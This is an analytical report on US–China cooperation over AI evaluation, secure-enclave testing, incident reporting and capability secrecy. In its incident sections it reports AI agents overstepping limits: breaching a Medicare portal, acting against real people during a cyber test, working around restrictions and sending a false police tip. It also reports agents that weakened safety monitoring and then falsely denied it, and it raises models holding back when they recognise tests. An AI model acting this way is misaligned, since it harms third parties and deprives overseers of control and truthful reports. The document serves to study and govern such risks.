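Researching verification methods together is still among the safer options, but using them is harder. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how the owner secures the site. Open development helps to expose backdoors in software, but confirming that a finished chip matches its published design is much harder. The risk of sabotage therefore looks higher than the table suggests when verification depends on special chips.

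A single rating for infrastructure is not much use, because the category includes both shared supercomputers, which a partner could use to train dangerous models, and testing software, which is harmless by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. Inspect sends questions to a model, gives it tools if the test requires them, marks the answers and keeps a log, and it comes with many public tests. A Chinese laboratory can download it and read the code to check for backdoors. Bucknall and colleagues accept that sharing such software probably exposes no national secrets.

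The ranking does not cover harm that the model itself causes during a test. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents had used their internet access during a cyber evaluation to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of its work. A rival that tests powerful agents could have the same accident, so an agency has good reason to share ways of containing them.

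Evaluations carry the risks already described, and joint testing may also require one side to give the other access to a model. These concerns apply to tests of dangerous abilities, but are much weaker for tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers, which Bucknall and colleagues also consider safer. The laboratory's test for deception is mostly like the latter, since it contains no weapons knowledge and the laboratory can remove any sensitive prompts.

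### What national institutes test together

The institutes that produced the best-practice guide have the most experience of joint testing. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network took its present name in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator. China is not among the members, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

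For its first joint exercise, in 2024, the network ran tests on both Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, to see how well the two worked together. The second, in February 2025, compared tests in different languages. The third, whose results were published in July 2025, was the largest up to then and covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names participants from every member except the United States.

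In one half of the third exercise, Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The institutes used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The agents behaved safely about 40% of the time in English, and the best result in any language was about 57%. An earlier exercise with ordinary conversations had found safe behaviour up to about 99% of the time, though with different models and subjects. The institutes also had other AI models mark the results. These models disagreed with human markers in 23% to 28% of cases and were usually more lenient.

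In the other half, British, Australian and EU evaluators gave two open-weight models hacking tasks from public tests. They changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of words), hardly helped. But the agents had run into faults in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

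These are useful things to know, and they revealed very little. Because the institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods, they could use largely public tasks and refer to the models as A to F. American and Chinese evaluators could run a similar exercise, perhaps as part of the exchange on testing practice that the two governments are planning. They would learn little about each other's unreleased models, though, and those are the most likely to cause an accident nobody has prepared for.

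### Testing a model without seeing it

A test of an unreleased model creates a problem for both sides. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator does not want to hand over its questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this problem with sets. Let *P* be the information that a party wants to keep private and *R* the information that it requires from the other. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

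P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer has good reason to protect. The developer may want to know exactly what the evaluator is doing to its model, while the evaluator wants to keep its method secret so that nobody can prepare for it. The evaluator usually sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and the test's makers withheld their most secret questions.

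A secure enclave offers a way out. It is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. In the method that Trask and colleagues describe, a test goes as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret number into each chip, from which the chip makes a key that nobody else has. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory, so the cloud company that runs the computer cannot read it.
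2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with its key. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side inspects the other's code. It may black out secret passages, but the enclave checks that these use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
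5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

The method has developed quickly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early trial by the UK institute and the AI company Anthropic. The test took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and both the model and the biology questions were already public. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* still described it as unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

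In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such test with a company's secret model and another organisation's secret questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, encrypted the questions and marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with private questions of its own. Trask and colleagues reported that the extra computing was less than 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the technology.

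The pilot still required trust. AVERI agreed to go ahead although it could not fully inspect proprietary parts of Google's software for running the model. The partners also relied on a Google service to check the chip's signature. The model ran on a single Nvidia chip. The largest models need many connected chips, a setup the team has not yet tried.

Rivals would find these conditions much harder to accept. An enclave is secure only if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company do not collude against the user. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and the chips came from Nvidia and Intel. A Chinese institute would be very unlikely to entrust its secret questions to three American companies, and a Chinese developer would be even less willing to upload its best model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building similar protection into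 AI chips, which could also prove that a developer had tested the right model at regular intervals during training. But both sides would still need to trust the chips' manufacturer.

A developer could submit a safer version of its model than the one it uses, so it is important to have proof that the evaluator tested the right one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let others check that two models are the same without learning anything about them. A rival would also need some assurance that the identifier was genuine.

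Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, and a score reveals how capable the model is. An agency could disclose less by releasing only whether the model had crossed a threshold, but then nobody could tell whether a model that fell below it lacked a skill, ran into a fault or recognised the test and held back. In the joint exercise, evaluators found faults in the test environment by reading records of what the agents had done. Two rivals that wanted to detect deception would therefore have to let someone read at least some of the model's answers, and agree on who that should be.

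## Can incident data be shared between rival states?

Even good tests miss faults that appear only when people use a model for real work. When such a fault causes an accident, the record of the accident may be the best evidence other developers can get. But that record is sensitive because it describes how somebody's systems failed.

### What an incident report contains

A thorough report on an AI incident would identify the model, its task, and its tools and permissions. It would describe what the model did at each step, how it got past any safeguards, how people noticed, and how much harm it did. If investigators had found the cause, the report would explain it and describe the fix.

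Other AI platforms would want to know how OpenAI's swarm of agents got into Hugging Face in July, but criminals could use a description of the method to attack any platform that had not yet closed the same gap. A log of how the agents divided the work would help defenders recognise another swarm, but a rival could use it to judge how good OpenAI's agents were at hacking. An account of why nobody stopped them sooner would point to weaknesses in the company's oversight. The incident report might also contain commercial secrets, such as the design of an unreleased product.

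Some of these details become safer to share with time. An attack path loses most of its value once everyone has fixed the weakness, although a flaw in widely used cryptography could take years to repair. A company will want to hide a gap in its oversight until the gap is closed, but other companies with the same gap most need to hear about it before then.

### Warnings and lessons

What an incident report must contain depends on how the recipient will use it. A hospital whose computers are under attack by a company's runaway AI agents needs to know within hours how to recognise and block them and whom to call, but not what went wrong in training. Researchers who want to prevent the next incident need to know the cause, but they can wait some months for it and seldom need the names of the company or its victims. An agency could therefore send a warning immediately and explain the cause in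 a later report that leaves out identifying details.

Software security already works roughly like this. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately first. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to issue a fix before it publishes the details.

A warning between rival states can also keep an accident from looking like an attack. If a swarm of American AI agents turned up in the network of a Chinese power company, Beijing might well assume that Washington had sent it. Washington could send a message saying that nobody had ordered the intrusion and listing the accounts and internet addresses the agents were using. Chinese engineers could check the list and use it to help stop the agents, though the message would not prove American innocence.

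### How aviation got people to report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. A year later, the FAA gave the job to the space agency NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database. The FAA promises not to use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of crime or accident. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports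 it within ten days will usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports, and sends out alerts when one reveals an immediate hazard.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, extends some of this protection across borders. Under its standards, authorities should not use safety data to discipline or prosecute staff, or release it to the public. The standards make exceptions for crime, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A designated authority can also allow disclosure if it decides the benefits outweigh the damage to future reporting. After an accident, the country where it happened must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and they may send experts to the investigation.

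These rules have partly held up between the United States and China. In March 2022 a Boeing 737 of China Eastern Airlines crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. American investigators took part in the investigation and helped recover data from the flight recorders. China was less open with its own public. By 2025 it had still not published its findings, and its regulator had refused a request for them, saying that release could endanger national security.

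An AI agency could follow aviation in separating the people who collect incident reports from those who punish mistakes, which would make engineers at a laboratory more willing to come forward. It would do less to reassure their employer, because reporting an incident may reveal what the company's next model can do, while an airline gives away little by admitting that its pilots misread a chart.

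### How the nuclear industry shares its accidents

A nuclear accident followed the same pattern as the TWA crash. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 those operators faced the same valve failure and made the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted.

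The United States, Russia, China and other countries now share lessons from incidents at nuclear power plants through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. A coordinator in each country selects events that others could learn from and describes what happened, why, and what the plant changed. Only regulators, operators and other approved organisations can read the full reports, but the two agencies publish general summaries. Access is limited mainly to encourage frank reporting. The system's main weakness is that each country decides which events to submit.

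The companies that run the plants founded a separate body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Members send each other reports of events. Teams of engineers from other companies also visit each plant for a few weeks and give its managers a confidential assessment. Operators can speak more freely because neither the public nor a regulator is present, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a plant has acted on the advice.

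The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) would be a useful model for AI because it does not require governments to be on good terms. But its members have more reason to share information than AI companies do. Most of them sell electricity in different markets, so they lose little by helping each other, and an accident at any plant turns people against all of them. AI companies would also suffer from a rival's disaster, but they compete for the same customers.

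### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive material on their shoes. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

Under the convention, a state must immediately notify any country an accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA, if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. The state first reports the time, exact place and nature of the accident. It then supplies what others need to protect themselves, such as the probable cause, the size of the release and the weather, and can mark information as confidential. Every member names a contact point. A state can meet these duties without explaining how to build a reactor.

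The negotiators also allowed for military secrecy. The convention covers reactors wherever they are, including those in submarines, but does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States may report these voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would. An AI agreement could likewise start with civilian systems, though the boundary between civilian and military would be less clear because an army and an insurance company may use the same model.

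The convention has no penalties, so a state can stay silent if it wants to. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. *Airborne Concentrations and Chemical Considerations of Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017* (Masson and colleagues, 2019) traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. Other countries at least knew something had happened, because they could measure the ruthenium in the air. An AI accident doesn't release anything that other countries can measure in the air. The victim of a break-in may notice it, but if a model deceives its developer inside a laboratory, nobody outside can detect it.

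### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

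Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Who learned |
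|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September | The Australian government |
| OpenAI's published cases of misbehaviour | Mostly May and June | By 16 October | Everyone |
| Claude sends the false police tip | July | About two months later | The Philadelphia police |
| Claude's other actions on real websites | During evaluations and internal use | 9 October | Everyone |

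None of this was fast enough to serve as a warning. If the Medicare breach had exposed patients to fraud, the people who could have protected them would have lost about three months. The Philadelphia police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable, but part of the delay was the time Anthropic took to detect the problem. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't cover incidents the company has missed.

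The disclosures are more useful as lessons. On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. Because OpenAI published the cases, Chinese laboratories can use them as easily as American ones to check how their own agents interpret similar instructions. An agency could also collect the details that companies leave out of public accounts and ask every company the same questions. At present each company chooses what to publish, so a long list of incidents may reflect worse models, better monitoring or more honesty.

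### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the initial report. A company has two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, and ten to report a death.

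The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and national security when handling the information they receive. But it lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. This gives European officials a legal basis for sharing incident data with a foreign regulator, though they may never sign such an agreement with China.

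California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The office may pass them to the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

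California's narrow definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because its direct effects were minor. Aviation and nuclear reporting get much of their value from such events, which did little harm but could have done much more. The California law also does not require a company to tell a victim abroad.

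China's rules require faster reporting, at least for incidents that count as cybersecurity breaches. Since November 2025 many network operators have had four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one. The Chinese government might therefore learn of an accident at a Chinese company within hours, while the US government might not learn of an American one for two weeks, and then only if California passed on the report, so any warning to China could be delayed or never sent.

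### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments began working on a channel for such warnings in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no date (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement.

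Officials held the first session in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted an emergency hotline and hoped to agree with China on the main risks, including agents that escape control.

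The two governments announced their agreement at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, though the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Both texts provide for the dialogue, the incident channel and another exchange in November, but neither defines an incident.

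China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear which channel they would use if an AI system caused a military accident.

China seems to have wanted detailed rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to discuss specifics in November. In a commentary reprinted by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account said the governments needed to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side failed to report. It also argued for keeping records as well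 as raising alarms, because nobody can see how the risks are changing without a collection of cases.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange testing practices and ways of keeping human judgement in command. The governments would then use the channel for warnings and the dialogue to share lessons, although Bessent did not say that these would include lessons from past incidents.

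Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC after the meeting that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

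The clearest result was a principle about the military use of AI, which does not oblige either government to report anything. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

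Less progress is visible on the channel itself. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a November session or any rules for the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments have not settled

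The most important gap is the lack of a threshold for reporting. If governments report only disasters, the channel may go unused for years, and nobody will have practised with it when a disaster comes. But recipients will stop reading if governments report every odd action by an agent. The IAEA handles this with a public scale from 0 to 7, and asks countries to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. A similar scale for AI would have to account for near misses, because a harmless escape by a very capable model may be more important than a damaging mistake by a weak one.

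The governments may find it difficult to agree on such a scale because they use the same words differently. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI safety, notes that Xi has called for AI to be "secure and controllable". Each government can use such words to mean protecting people from accidents or protecting its own technology and security from foreigners. Chinese officials might classify a chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party as a serious incident, while American officials might consider the chatbot to be working normally.

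Staffing matters as much as the wording. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI warning could fail in the same way if it went to a diplomat who did not know which company or power grid operator to call. In Lim and Kok's report on the American proposal, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends designated contact points, a common way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. Lim and Kok also point out that the private sector has no role so far, although the companies run the models and hold the logs.

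Reply times and the level of detail are also unsettled. A reply that takes two days is of little use while agents are moving through the recipient's networks. The first message could follow the 1986 nuclear convention and give the time, place and nature of the event, then whatever the other side needs to protect itself. For AI, that would mean which systems are affected, how to recognise the agents, any way to stop them, and whether the developer still has control. The sender could keep the model's design, weights and test scores secret.

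### Could such a channel do harm?

A false alarm could make a crisis worse. An American official who reported that AI agents had escaped might be mistaken about where they were heading, and China might disconnect important systems unnecessarily or suspect a trick. A state could also send an attack and then report it as an accident. These risks are good reasons to mark early reports as unconfirmed and to include evidence the recipient can check, but weaker reasons to have no channel at all, since a government that sees foreign agents in its networks will draw its own conclusions even without a report.

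Intelligence gathering is a more serious worry. The recipient of each alert would learn something about the sender's systems and could ask follow-up questions mainly to learn more. The US and Chinese governments also have a record of keeping software flaws for their own use. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that some of these reports reach the intelligence services. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before it told Microsoft. The method leaked, and criminals and other states later used it in attacks such as WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

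Warning another country about an attack it already faces is usually a tolerable risk, because that country can already see much of what the warning would reveal. Sharing a detailed lesson about an attack that has not yet reached the other country is riskier, but the sender could wait until companies have fixed the flaw, and an agency could remove sensitive details before passing the report on. Lessons about why a model misbehaved, such as OpenAI's account of agents that misread routine instructions, are much less useful to a spy.

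The objection best supported by history is that a rival state will not answer in a crisis. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China has also suspended dialogues to show displeasure, as it did after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan in 2022.

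Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of such talks, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both groups are tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's personal contacts, but the more pessimistic group has experience of official negotiations. Kimmel still recommends that the governments talk directly about incidents they have observed and what they learned from them.

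A government is most likely to stay silent when an incident is embarrassing or involves its armed forces, so the two governments should not rely on the channel in those cases. They could make silence less likely in other cases by using the channel often for small matters, so that the people at each end know each other and a call does not by itself signal a crisis. A second route that a political quarrel is less likely to close would also help. If their governments gave permission in advance, engineers at American and Chinese companies could warn each other directly about agents in each other's systems, as nuclear operators warn each other through WANO.

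## How well does secrecy about AI capabilities work, and what does it cost?

An agency that withholds a training method or the details of a break-in gains little if others soon get the information another way, and it will have denied other developers a useful warning.

### What a lead of a few months can buy

A secret about capabilities can be worth keeping even if it lasts only a few months. If a new model can find software flaws that people have missed for decades, its developer can use those months to help hospitals and browser makers fix them before criminals have anything similar. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories called this period the "defenders' window"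 (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

A lead also leaves time for safety work. A company that is six months ahead can spend two of those months testing a model for deception and still release it first. If its methods have leaked and a competitor is two weeks behind, it will lose the lead by running the same tests.

Another argument for secrecy is that an agency can publish a withheld finding later, but it cannot make a published one secret again. Officials therefore have good reason to wait when they are unsure and a bad release could be catastrophic. That reason is weaker if the finding could prevent accidents that are already happening.

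### How long a lead lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement. For each major open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew because no better open-weight model appeared in the following month. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

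Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months when models are compared by the length of task they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven months on tests of cyber ability. A lead in cyber ability, the skill that most worries security agencies, therefore seems to last about half a year.

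Raschka's figures show no steady trend in the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, but the studies used different tests, so comparing their estimates doesn't show that the gap is closing.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Developers may have reached the same scores months earlier with private models, so their secrets may have lasted longer than the gap suggests. A matching score also does not show that the follower learned the leader's method, because the follower may have found another one. The figures measure how long an ability stays exclusive, which matters more for preventing misuse than how long any particular method stays secret.

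### How knowledge spreads

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's figures. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, mainly by rewarding answers that a computer could check. OpenAI had kept an important advance exclusive for about four months, and after that anyone could read how to do something very similar.

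It is still unclear how much DeepSeek worked out for itself. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek's paper describes a method that does not depend on another model's reasoning. Both explanations may be partly true.

| Route | What spreads | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Whatever the authors include, to everyone | Review before release |
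| Staff moves | Which ideas worked and which failed | Telling fewer people, paying them to stay |
| Theft | Documents, code or weights | Better security, though a determined state may still get in |
| Training on another model's output | Abilities, but not the method behind them | Blocking suspicious users or not releasing the model |
| Independent discovery | The same idea, or one that works as well | Only limits on other people's research |

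Secrets are hard to protect when staff change jobs, because people remember what they learned. An engineer may leave every document behind and still know that a promising approach failed after three months of work. California, where many of the leading companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Some employees also take documents. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

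Even perfect security would not stop others from discovering a company's secrets independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ told almost nobody, but four years later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method and published it. The method became known by their initials, RSA, and was protecting much of the internet by the time GCHQ revealed its earlier discovery in 1997. An AI developer's secret may last less than four years, because many developers are working on the same problems with similar models.

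### Could governments monitor the research itself?

To keep a method secret for longer, governments would have to restrict the research that might lead others to it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how countries could check compliance with such restrictions. It lists 28 possible measures, from interviewing researchers to monitoring chip factories. The paper builds on the draft treaty against superintelligence that Scher wrote with colleagues, but it does not settle which research to forbid.

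Governments would rely mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find secret projects. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, as the US financial regulator does, and offering asylum to their families. Known AI laboratories would accept resident auditors and monitoring software on employees' computers. They would also submit research plans in advance and results before publication. An AI system could check a laboratory's code for forbidden methods and report only whether it found any.

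Inspectors would also check large training runs for new algorithms. Someone who found a better method on a few hidden chips could not use it in the monitored data centres, which would hold most of the world's computing power.

Ideas are harder to secure than chips or weights. A large number of chips needs a building and a lot of electricity. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, so a company can watch for unusually large transfers. But an algorithmic secret is often small enough for an employee to carry out in their head.

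Testing new ideas can also take little compute. According to an analysis Scher cites, the developers of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, could have produced about half of the innovations behind these models with fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

There are some reasons for optimism about a ban on AI capabilities research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is few enough to track. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on this research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

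Scher is "uncertain" how easily countries could verify the restrictions. The hardest problem would be a data centre that inspectors did not know about. Automation makes this problem worse, because once AI systems can do the research, a secret project still needs chips but no longer needs experts who might reveal it. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so a treaty signed in the next few years would probably face this harder version of the problem. Scher also warns that governments could abuse the same measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

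### The weaknesses AI found in cryptography

A government tried a narrower restriction in 2026. Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied together to give a known result. Anyone who discovers a much faster way to solve these problems may be able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

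VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US government and the leading AI companies had been discussing such discoveries in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

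On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause in research into cryptographic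 weaknesses, but two unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused it at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the sources said Anthropic's pause began in October.

The case is evidence both for and against secrecy. The companies and the government kept the findings from the public for months. As late as 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to doubt rumours that laboratories were withholding breakthroughs in encryption. But two companies had independently found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other, so a third, perhaps a Chinese one, may well find them too.

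Attackers could use a description of the weaknesses to choose targets and plan attacks, and a bank could use it to decide which of its systems to replace first. The bank could begin with just the name of the affected algorithm, but even the name might be dangerous. The experiments on automated alignment research suggest that AI agents can often find a fix once they know what is wrong with a model, so similar agents might find an attack once they know which algorithm is weak.

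Attackers could also act faster than defenders, because they could use a method as soon as they had enough computing power to run it, while defenders have to replace software, and sometimes hardware, in millions of places. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems. These replacements also won't protect encrypted messages that someone records now and learns to read later.

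### Should the research stop as well?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But Goldwasser opposes slowing down the research. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on it.

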